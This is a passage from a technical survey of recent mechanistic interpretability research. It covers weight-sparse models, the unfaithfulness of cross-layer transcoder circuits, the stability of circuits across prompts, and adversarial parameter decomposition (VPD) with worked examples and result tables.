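The bracket circuit is much harder to find from weights alone, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The team could work out only part of the mechanism for variable types. They studied three circuits by hand, all chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

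The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability, mainly because current chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and are little faster when scattered numbers are zero. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the team found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

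### Readable circuits that the model does not use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the work with two-layer models trained on short stories. Drori had also written the post on sparsely connected transcoders, under the username jacobcd52. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less than on the pronoun tasks. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not match what the models were doing.

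In the first, Drori changed the task of matching pronouns to names so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, a rule that a model would not learn from stories. The search still found a circuit that followed this rule with over 95% accuracy. It had about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task.

Parts of the model also behaved differently inside the circuits. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the original model, but equally to every token in the circuit for the real pronoun task. That circuit worked only because the channels the head copied were nearly inactive except on names. Another node was positive for male names in the original model but negative for female names in the circuit.

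The circuits differed most clearly from the original model on new prompts. Drori searched for circuits using sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The original model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori repeated the search 100 times, and 77 of the runs reached the required accuracy, but many of the circuits they found were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts.

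Layer normalisation may account for some of this. Removing most of a model makes the residual vector shorter, so the final normalisation magnifies what remains, and a few weak contributions to the right answer can become decisive. Fixing the normalisation at its original scale made the circuits much larger, and improved their behaviour on same-gender prompts in one model but worsened it in another.

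Drori concluded that the search for circuits was flawed, and that the results were weak evidence about whether sparse training itself is promising. Another important difference from the original was that Drori set discarded parts to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues had replaced them with their averages. Drori later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, but that the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have had about 100 nodes.

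One commenter on the post was surprised that zeros had given smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite, but thought the evidence that nodes changed their behaviour was very clear. Another had seen similar problems in graphs built from pieces of a model's weights. In a large network, one can choose removals whose effects cancel so that the network produces the right answer. This commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded parts to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it works under the worst choice.

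### One weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set a single MLP weight to zero, ran the otherwise complete model on ordinary text, and recorded where its predictions changed. A language model then used those passages to write up to 100 short programs, each a guess at when the weight matters.

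To test a program on new text, they kept the weight only where the program said that it mattered. This had to restore at least 75% of the loss in accuracy that removing the weight had caused. Keeping the weight everywhere else had to restore no more than 25%. The shares of nonzero weights that reliably passed were:

| Model | Reliable descriptions |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15% |
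| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed in the sparse models. This result supports the claim that sparse training makes a model easier to understand, and it does not rely on the search that Drori criticised. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed, and describing when a weight matters does not explain what it does in those cases.

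### Describing a model or replacing it

Sparse training shows that some language models have sparse, partly readable connections, but not that existing models have a sparse description. Jacobian SAEs and masked transcoders address the question of existing models directly, but neither has produced an accurate sparse account of a whole model. In the note on kinds of sparsity, Leo Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside of the OpenAI approach, accepted to get clean circuits.

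Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before every attention and MLP layer. In a pair of four-layer models, they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other kind of quote. A similar experiment on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently represents the same distinctions, but it may compute them through different connections.

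Some evidence suggests that existing models are sparser than they look. Arora and colleagues found that for circuits, ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, though their connections vary with the prompt. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for sparsity in the weights of trained models. They approximated each weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A, together with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others.

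The team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small in this way and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both had 26.8 million nonzero weights:

| Method | Training text | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, then retrained | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion tokens | 3.45 |

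The retraining adjusted only the nonzero entries, so it added no connections. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were broadly similar in size. On the other two, removing the circuits hurt the factorised model's performance but hardly affected the model trained from scratch.

This makes sparse training look less necessary, at least at this level of sparsity. However, Yan and colleagues also found circuits by replacing discarded units with averages, so their circuits may have some of the faults that Drori described. Their units read from the dense model's own neurons and channels, many of which are polysemantic, so a unit with few connections can still be hard to interpret. The factors have about a third as many nonzero entries as the matrices they replace, whereas in OpenAI's sparsest models only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. No one yet knows whether an accurate description of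 an existing model could be anywhere near that sparse.

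## Tests of whether composed circuits match the model (2025–2026)

The circuits Drori found in sparse models gave the right answers by steps that the full models did not use. Those circuits only had to match the model's choices on one task. A cross-layer transcoder has to match the output of every MLP layer on far more varied text, but it can still produce those outputs by the wrong steps.

### Right outputs, wrong steps

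Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which put a list in the same order by different procedures. The problem is less acute for SAEs because they only describe what a layer's activations contain. A transcoder also represents how the layer computes its output from its input, and it can get that computation wrong even if every output is right.

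Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then made a single data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that detects p as a whole and outputs p, although nothing in the original layer detects p as a whole. The new feature is accurate and lowers the sparsity penalty, because one feature is active instead of three.

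The difference appears when the input changes slightly. Suppose the new feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes (1, 1, 1, 0, …). At p its activation is 1, so its output is exactly right. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the original layer's first three outputs become 1.1, 1 and 1, but the transcoder's all become 1.1.

The layer's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, describes all such small changes. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, estimated from random directions to save compute. The penalty removed the memorised feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah asks readers to treat the note's claims with low confidence, and doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a layer spreads a feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian contains traces of those other features, which a good transcoder should leave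 out.

Published transcoders are far from a perfect match. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated their comparison of Jacobians on six transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoders in late layers scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the MLP's own neurons. As before, neuron features accounted for nearly all of the match.

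### Predicting the effect of a change

*Circuit Tracing* uses "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean the extent to which a replacement model and the original respond alike to perturbations. The per-prompt replacement model needs this kind of test because its error terms guarantee that it matches the original when nothing is perturbed, so that agreement doesn't show whether the two respond alike to a perturbation.

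Researchers read the results of an intervention from the original model. In the Texas and California experiment, for example, the original model answered "Sacramento". This matters because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, a substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that then fail to appear.

Ameisen and colleagues removed every active feature in turn on 20 prompts. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the change in the model's output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. For pairs of features, they compared the first feature's influence on the second in the graph with how much the second changed when they removed the first. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both measures put the pairs in the same order.

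This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which others. It is weaker evidence about the sign and exact size of each effect, because the comparison ignores sign and uses only ranks. Part of the agreement is also automatic, as in the acronym experiment, because direct effects depend on the same weights as the graph.

A more demanding experiment applied the same perturbation to the 18-layer model and its per-prompt replacement, then compared how their activations changed at each later layer. One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Both figures would result if the replacement's change had the right length but pointed 37 degrees away from the model's, since cos 37° ≈ 0.8 and the error would be 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

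As the discrepancies compounded over later layers, the predicted direction of the change gradually became less accurate, and the predicted size could become wildly wrong. The team suspected layer normalisation, because the original model recalculates the number it divides by after a perturbation and the replacement model doesn't. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but they made the errors in size worse and seemed to make the direction slightly less accurate. Per-layer transcoders had similar errors in direction. They predicted the size of the change better one layer later, but for the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster.

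This is a problem for long chains of features. If agreement fell by a factor of 0.8 at every layer, it would be about 0.33 after five layers and 0.11 after ten. Real errors may not multiply this way, but the measurements support claims about effects a few layers away much better than claims about a path through the whole model. A graph with few steps is not necessarily more reliable, because one edge can span many layers, and in the original model the change can affect everything in between.

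The interventions in the team's case studies mostly succeeded, but they tested only whether whole groups of features rose or fell. The team writes that a graph would ideally predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

Removing features one at a time may miss those that matter as a group. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that in CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, removing a single feature usually had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had an effect when removed alone. The paper attributes this to redundancy.

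### The Copenhagen chain

A transcoder that has to predict each layer's output from that layer's real input can't compute in a very different way from the model. Olah notes that sorting algorithms forced to have the same memory contents after every operation would probably have to be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) relax this constraint, because a feature that reads at layer 1 can supply part of layer 10's output.

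*Circuit Tracing* gives an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The graph from per-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaces with features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read and tracing more reliable. If a per-layer dictionary lacks one of the seven features, the chain breaks and researchers can't follow it back to its source.

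In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a feature for Denmark, and the city and country features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT's graph shows no such feedback, so the two graphs make different predictions about the original model. If the per-layer graph is right, suppressing the Denmark feature in the middle layers should weaken the later signal for Copenhagen, whereas in the CLT's graph that signal is already settled at layer 1. The team did not establish which graph is correct, and says only that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the model really has this feedback.

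### Why a shortcut can cost less

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the way CLTs are trained favours such omissions. It tests this on a tiny network with weights set by hand, so the correct steps are known. The network decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d, where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. It has two MLP layers. Four neurons in the first compute

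e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and one neuron in the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The four therefore sum to 2 when both pairs differ, which makes i equal to 1. Otherwise, i is 0.

Per-layer transcoders recovered both steps, and their second-layer features read only e, f, g and h. A CLT with 32 features per layer also reconstructed every output perfectly, but with a strong enough sparsity penalty it used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final result at the same time.

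The CLT's graph misrepresents the dependencies in the original network. Blocking the signal from the first layer to the second makes it impossible for the original network to compute i, but in the CLT's graph, the final result doesn't depend on that signal.

The sparsity penalty explains why training favors the lookup table. Each active feature adds tanh(k‖w‖z) to the penalty, where k is a constant, w is the feature's output vectors joined into one, and z is its activation. Suppose k and all activations are 1, and writing each value takes a vector of length 1. When a and c are true and b and d are false, a faithful description needs three active features, for e, g and i, with a total penalty of 3 × tanh(1), or about 2.28. A single feature that writes all three values has a joined vector of length √3 and a penalty of tanh(√3), or about 0.94. Both descriptions reconstruct the network perfectly,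 so the single feature has the lower total loss.

The paper acknowledges that lookup tables are limited by their size. The network needs five neurons to compare two pairs of inputs, and the table needs four features for the true cases. For ten pairs, a network of the same design would need 21 neurons, but the table would need 1,024 features. Because the penalty counts only active features, a large dictionary can hold many such tables, but not one for every calculation in a language model.

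The paper suggests several remedies, such as letting each feature write only to the next five layers or so. The most promising, according to the paper, is to add up the lengths of a feature's output vectors layer by layer, instead of taking the length of the joined vector. In the example above, that would raise the penalty on the shortcut only from 0.94 to 0.98, because tanh has almost levelled off. Someone who had tried this change while training CLTs for Qwen-3 replied that it made little difference to how active features were distributed over layers.

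Another reader thought that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on numbers other than 1 and −1. The two procedures can give different outputs on such numbers. For example, if the lookup table consists of features like ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), then with a = 1.25, b = −1.25 and c = d = 1, the original network gives i = 0.5, while all four lookup features stay off and give 0. One of the researchers answered that two procedures could also agree on every possible input and still be different, as repeated addition and long multiplication are. An account of the model's steps therefore has to match its procedure as well as its outputs, although differences in outputs on new inputs are much easier to find.

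### Signs of shortcuts in language models

Nobody knows the correct circuits in a real language model, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small in the same way. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the output came from the first two layers, whereas the per-layer transcoders' contribution built up steadily with depth.

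These patterns fit the theory, but merging copies of a concept would also shift activity towards early layers, even in a faithful CLT. The numbers alone are not enough to tell whether the shift comes from merging or from the loss of real steps.

In one case study, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" almost with certainty at the end of the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph includes late-layer features for lists of present-tense verbs and features for forms of "sell". The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These results suggest that the verb-list features are part of the model's general grammar.

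The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT. Its graph runs mostly from features for individual tokens in the first two layers straight to "sell". This suggests that the model has memorised the text, while the per-layer transcoders' graph suggests that it applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction. The experiments favour the grammar explanation, since the verb features affect the original model. The researchers concede that the CLT could be right about this prompt and that the per-layer transcoders could have introduced intermediate structure that the model lacks. A reader objected that the case may only show that this CLT missed a feature.

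### Does a task have a stable circuit?

Even a faithful graph explains only one prompt. A natural next step would be to combine the graphs for many prompts into a circuit for each task, then combine those circuits. This works only if the same parts recur across prompts for the same task and circuits for different tasks differ in informative ways.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both conditions on five models with up to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, multiple-choice science questions and choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. Each task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of its examples.

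They measured consistency as the share of an average example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. For specificity, they removed the task's own circuit and then those of the other tasks, and compared the loss of accuracy. Gemma 2 2B is the only model on which they also tested SAE features:

| Unit | Number in the model | Consistency | Extra loss from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
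| Attention heads and MLP layers | 234 | 91–100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The last column is a share of the model's normal accuracy. Circuits made of whole heads and layers are stable, but removing another task's circuit hurts a task as much as removing its own. Circuits made of neurons or features are specific to their tasks, but they leave out most of what the model uses on any one example. The one clear advantage of feature circuits over neuron circuits is that they contain about a tenth as many units.

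In the name task, removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the right name much less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example.

A circuit built from recurring features would therefore miss the most interesting part of this task, and one that included every feature from every example would keep growing as researchers added prompts. The model may still have a general rule. A rule such as "repeat the name that appeared only once" could act on different features for Mary and for John. The method would count these features as unrelated, so researchers would have to recognise that they play the same role in order to combine the circuits. The study did not include CLT features,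 so it is unknown whether they would do better.

The circuit found for a task also depends on the attribution method. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits of heads and layers with an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. One of those methods gave circuits for two different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. Combining circuits from studies that used different methods could therefore mix differences between methods with differences between tasks.

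### Many circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, asked whether a task has only one circuit. They searched GPT-2 for sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers that could do a task when all other connections were set to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections.

For the name task, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both of which always ranked the right name higher. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as two random sets of the same sizes would. On other tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%. Twenty searches on the name task gave circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, but only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

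Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal use, but one of their own results seems to complicate this. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing, even though this removed only the 96 connections it shares with the second circuit and left the rest of the second circuit in place. Either the shared connections are disproportionately important, or other parts of the model interfere with the second circuit. The 11 connections common to all 20 circuits reached over 90% accuracy by themselves, which is some evidence for the first explanation.

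Three of those connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%. When the team excluded all three from the search, they could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy, but they could still find good circuits for each of the two name orders separately. Whether the three connections seem essential therefore depends on whether the two orders are treated as one task. Ge and colleagues had also found different features for the two orders.

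The search method is another reason for caution because, like Drori's, it looks for connections that work after everything else has been removed. A stricter target gives more consistent results. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits for the name task overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to choose the right name, but by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Replacement models have to match far more than those probabilities, so fewer alternatives are possible, though the Boolean example shows that some remain.

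Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. If the contributions of connections to an answer roughly add up, and the right answer wins by a margin, many different subsets of connections will be enough to produce it. Suppose the right name needs a score of 2 to win, and ten connections each add 0.5. Any four of them are enough, so there are 210 smallest circuits, and many pairs of these share no connections.

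In this example, though, the model uses all ten connections. The ambiguity comes from looking for the smallest sufficient set. An account of the whole model would have to list all ten connections and their strengths. Collecting one minimal circuit per task would not produce that list, because each search would return an arbitrary four of the ten.

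## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations (2025–2026)

A transcoder can reach the right output by the wrong steps because it is a different kind of network from the layer it replaces. Circuit searches usually test a circuit in only one way, by removing everything outside it at once. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid both problems. Researchers split the model's own weights into pieces and require that, on any input, the model still works when they remove any combination of the pieces that the input doesn't need.

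### Results and computation

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as the results of computations that the parameters and nonlinear functions carry out together. An SAE feature for Arabic shows that the model has recognised Arabic script, but not which weights it used to do so. A transcoder feature includes a computation, but that computation is the transcoder's and may differ from the model's.

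Any combination of weight pieces is a possible setting of the original network's weights, with the same neurons and attention heads, so researchers don't have to guess in advance what kind of simpler network could stand in for a layer. But they must assume that the model uses only some of its weights on each input. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the researchers conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

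The first version of the idea, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in 2025. It represents a network's parameters as a sum of vectors, each as long as the full parameter list. According to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, APD found the known mechanisms in several toy models, including features in superposition and representations spread over several layers. But each vector takes as much memory as the whole model, so using thousands of them would be impractical for a large model.

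Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), also from 2025, uses much smaller pieces. It trains a second network to predict which pieces are needed for a given input, and checks these predictions by randomly weakening the other pieces. Other researchers applied SPD to parts of GPT-2 Small. When Bushnaq and colleagues used only random checks on language models, they could still find ways of removing supposedly unneeded pieces that made the language model's predictions worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such removals during training.

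### Rank-one subcomponents and masks

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where each term u_c v_cᵀ is a parameter subcomponent and Δ is whatever the subcomponents leave out. Each subcomponent is a matrix of rank one, so it reads one direction and writes one direction. Given an input x, it outputs (v_c·x)u_c. If v_c is (1, 0), u_c is (0, 2) and x is (3, 5), the output is 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6). There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

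A separate network then estimates the causal importance g of every subcomponent at every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the model's output, and 0 means that the model doesn't need it there. To test these estimates, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1, and if g is 0, the subcomponent can be fully present, absent or anything in between. Δ always has an importance of 0, so the model has to work without it.

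The network that estimates importance is a large transformer that receives the language model's activations from every layer and can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model in the main experiment. The explanation includes its estimates of when each subcomponent matters, but not how it computes them.

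### Five terms in the loss

Let D(r) be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the model with masks built from r. VPD trains the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimise a weighted sum of five terms:

1. **Stochastic reconstruction:** D(r) for random values of r.
2. **Adversarial reconstruction:** D(r) for values of r that an optimiser has chosen to make D as large as it can.
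3. **Importance minimality:** Σ gᵖ, averaged over tokens, which favours using few subcomponents on each token. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a simple count.
4. **Frequency minimality:** Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + n_c), averaged over tokens, where n_c is the total of gᵖ for subcomponent c over the whole batch.
5. **Size of the leftover:** the mean square of the entries of Δ.

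The frequency term discourages subcomponents from combining unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent does job A on 1,000 tokens and job B on another 1,000. Splitting it into two leaves the importance term at 2,000 over the batch but lowers the frequency term from 2,000 × log₂(2,001), about 21,900, to 2 × 1,000 × log₂(1,001), about 19,900. Before adding this term, the researchers had seen subcomponents that did one job when v_c·x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

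The adversary also needs limits. Suppose 50 unneeded subcomponents each add 0.01 to some activation and another 50 each add −0.01. They cancel out, but an adversary that removed only the negative ones would leave a total of 0.5. With enough freedom, it could do this on every input and make almost any decomposition look wrong. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore make the adversary use the same r for every text in a batch, which forces it to find flaws that many inputs share. In training, the adversary keeps its choices from one batch to the next and adjusts them a few times per batch.

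### Merging explanations of two inputs

The adversarial term matters most for a global account. Suppose one prompt needs subcomponents A and B, and another needs B and C. Either prompt gives the right output if the model keeps only the subcomponents that the prompt needs. Now keep A, B and C for both prompts. On the first, C is unneeded, but the model is supposed to work with any combination of unneeded subcomponents present, so adding C should make no difference. The same is true of A on the second prompt. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets that inputs x₁ and x₂ need, then

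f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

where f(x | S) is the output on x when the model contains only the subcomponents in S. In principle, researchers could start from single prompts, merge their explanations into an account of a narrow task such as closing brackets, and continue until they had covered the whole model.

A weaker test would not allow this. Suppose someone makes a separate component for every text in the training data, chooses each one to give the right output on its own text, and adds one more so that they all sum to the original weights. This decomposition reconstructs every output perfectly and needs only one component per text, so it passes any test that removes all the unneeded components at once. But it is a lookup table that can be built without looking inside the model.

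The smallest example is a model with a single weight of 2, which outputs 2x. We can split the weight into a component of 2 for the first input, another of 2 for the second, and a third of −2 to bring the total back to 2. Each input gets the correct answer from its own component, but if we keep both inputs' components, the weight becomes 4 and both answers are wrong. Testing the first input with the second input's component left in reveals the problem. This test also counts two components that cancel each other out as needed, because removing only one changes the output, even if removing both doesn't.

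The argument doesn't guarantee a complete explanation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, warn that it could miss backup mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an answer, a decomposition can treat one as needed and the other as unneeded. The output is right whether or not the second mechanism is present, so no adversary can expose the omission. Both lines of the formula also hold only approximately, so a small error from merging two explanations could become large after thousands of mergers. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear how robust a decomposition has to be.

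Merging gives a set of weights, and even a correct set is not by itself an explanation that people can follow. The union over all inputs contains every subcomponent the model ever uses, which is practically the whole model. This union helps only if people can understand the subcomponents and how they interact.

### About 10,000 subcomponents

The main experiment uses a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and six attention heads per layer, trained on a subset of the Pile. The team decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters, but did not decompose the embedding matrices. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and used about 10,000. On average, 205 are active at each token, or 2.1% of those in use.

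These subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers in total, depending on how many belong to MLPs, so the decomposition is about the same size as the original matrices. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model had more than 100 virtual weights for every parameter, but that count covered the connections between units, and VPD's 10,000 subcomponents are only the units.

How well the decomposition predicts text depends on the masks. The table leaves out Δ throughout. Its last column gives the share of the original training after which the model itself predicted equally well:

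| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each in proportion to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the subcomponents that VPD identifies as needed raises the loss by 0.23 nats, which makes the correct token about 21% less probable on average. This drop is noticeable, and the last column makes it look worse because most of a model's improvement comes early in training. OpenAI's SAE with 16 million features recovered about 10% on that measure when it replaced activations at a single point in GPT-4, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

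The subcomponents seem about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. In one test, a language model had to spot the one text in a set that did not activate a given unit. When the team ignored importance values below 0.1, VPD scored similarly to ordinary per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. Increasing VPD's capacity did not split its subcomponents into narrower ones.

Two training runs do not find the same subcomponents, though. When the team matched each reading or writing direction with the most similar one from another run, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. Ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders reached 0.61. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has just one correct decomposition. Even so, a global account built on one run might look quite different from one built on another.

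### Transcoders with the same objective

When the team replaced all four MLP layers at once, VPD predicted text better than transcoders with the same number of active units, and also with the same number of active parameters. But the comparison favoured VPD because it trains on the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's output.

The team therefore trained transcoders on the final predictions too. This requires choosing what each transcoder receives as input. It can get the original model's activations ("clean" input), or activations that include the errors of the transcoders in earlier layers. The figures below show how much the loss rose, with the best results where the two inputs match:

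| Method | Clean input | Input with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean input | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on input with errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Transcoders can beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but fail badly under the others. Those trained on input with errors seem to have learned to correct for the errors of earlier transcoders, which no part of the original model does. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. VPD's results are more consistent because its training includes many combinations of intact and weakened matrices. For explaining the original model, this consistency matters more than a slightly lower loss in one setting.

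### Attention behaviours that span heads

Unlike transcoders, VPD can decompose attention layers in the same way as MLPs. The query matrices of a layer's heads stack into one large matrix, so a single subcomponent can write to several heads at once. Let x be the residual vector at the current token and y the one at an earlier token. A head's attention score is then approximately

Σ (v_q·x)(u_q·Ru_k)(v_k·y)

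where the sum runs over pairs of query subcomponents q and key subcomponents k. The vectors u_q and u_k contain only the parts that belong to this head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. The second attention layer has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which makes 720 pairs. The middle factor doesn't depend on the text, so researchers can read from the weights how strongly each pair interacts at each distance.

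One pair of subcomponents makes heads attend to recent tokens. The two are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, and their interaction is strongest at short distances in several heads. When the team removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing other query subcomponents had no visible effect. The information these heads read from the previous token largely differs from head to head, so they don't seem to be copies of one another.

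The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which is active on 16% of tokens. Some heads use this pair to find recent boundaries in the text, and another uses it to find more distant ones.

Another query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. It responds strongly in both "she is" and "it is", but usually affects the output only after words such as "it", "there" or "here". This is because it affects attention only if a matching key is present, and the two matching key subcomponents respond to those words. Together, the three subcomponents detect phrases like "there is" and "it seems", but only crudely, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

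These examples support the suspicion that single heads are often the wrong unit of study. They don't establish attention superposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues define more narrowly as a layer having more attention behaviours than the heads it spreads them over. This layer also calls for caution because the subcomponents of its MLP interact unusually often, and the team suspects that its decomposition is "somewhat pathological".

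### A princess and a bracket

To trace a circuit, the team calculates how much each active subcomponent contributes to later ones on a given prompt. The strength of an edge from a to b is the rate at which b changes with a, multiplied by a's activation and causal importance. They block routes through other subcomponents, so each edge measures only a direct effect. They then search for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts a chosen token when an adversary tampers with the rest.

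After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The circuit has 150 subcomponents, and its two strongest pathways are easy to follow. One carries the information that the princess is female to the word "lost", through attention in the last layer. The other identifies "lost" as a verb that a pronoun is likely to follow. Removing one subcomponent of the first pathway from the full model changes the top prediction to "his".

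Without the adversary, the search finds just six subcomponents, which correspond almost exactly to these two pathways. They look like a complete explanation:

| Circuit for "her" | Everything else removed | Adversary chooses what to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |

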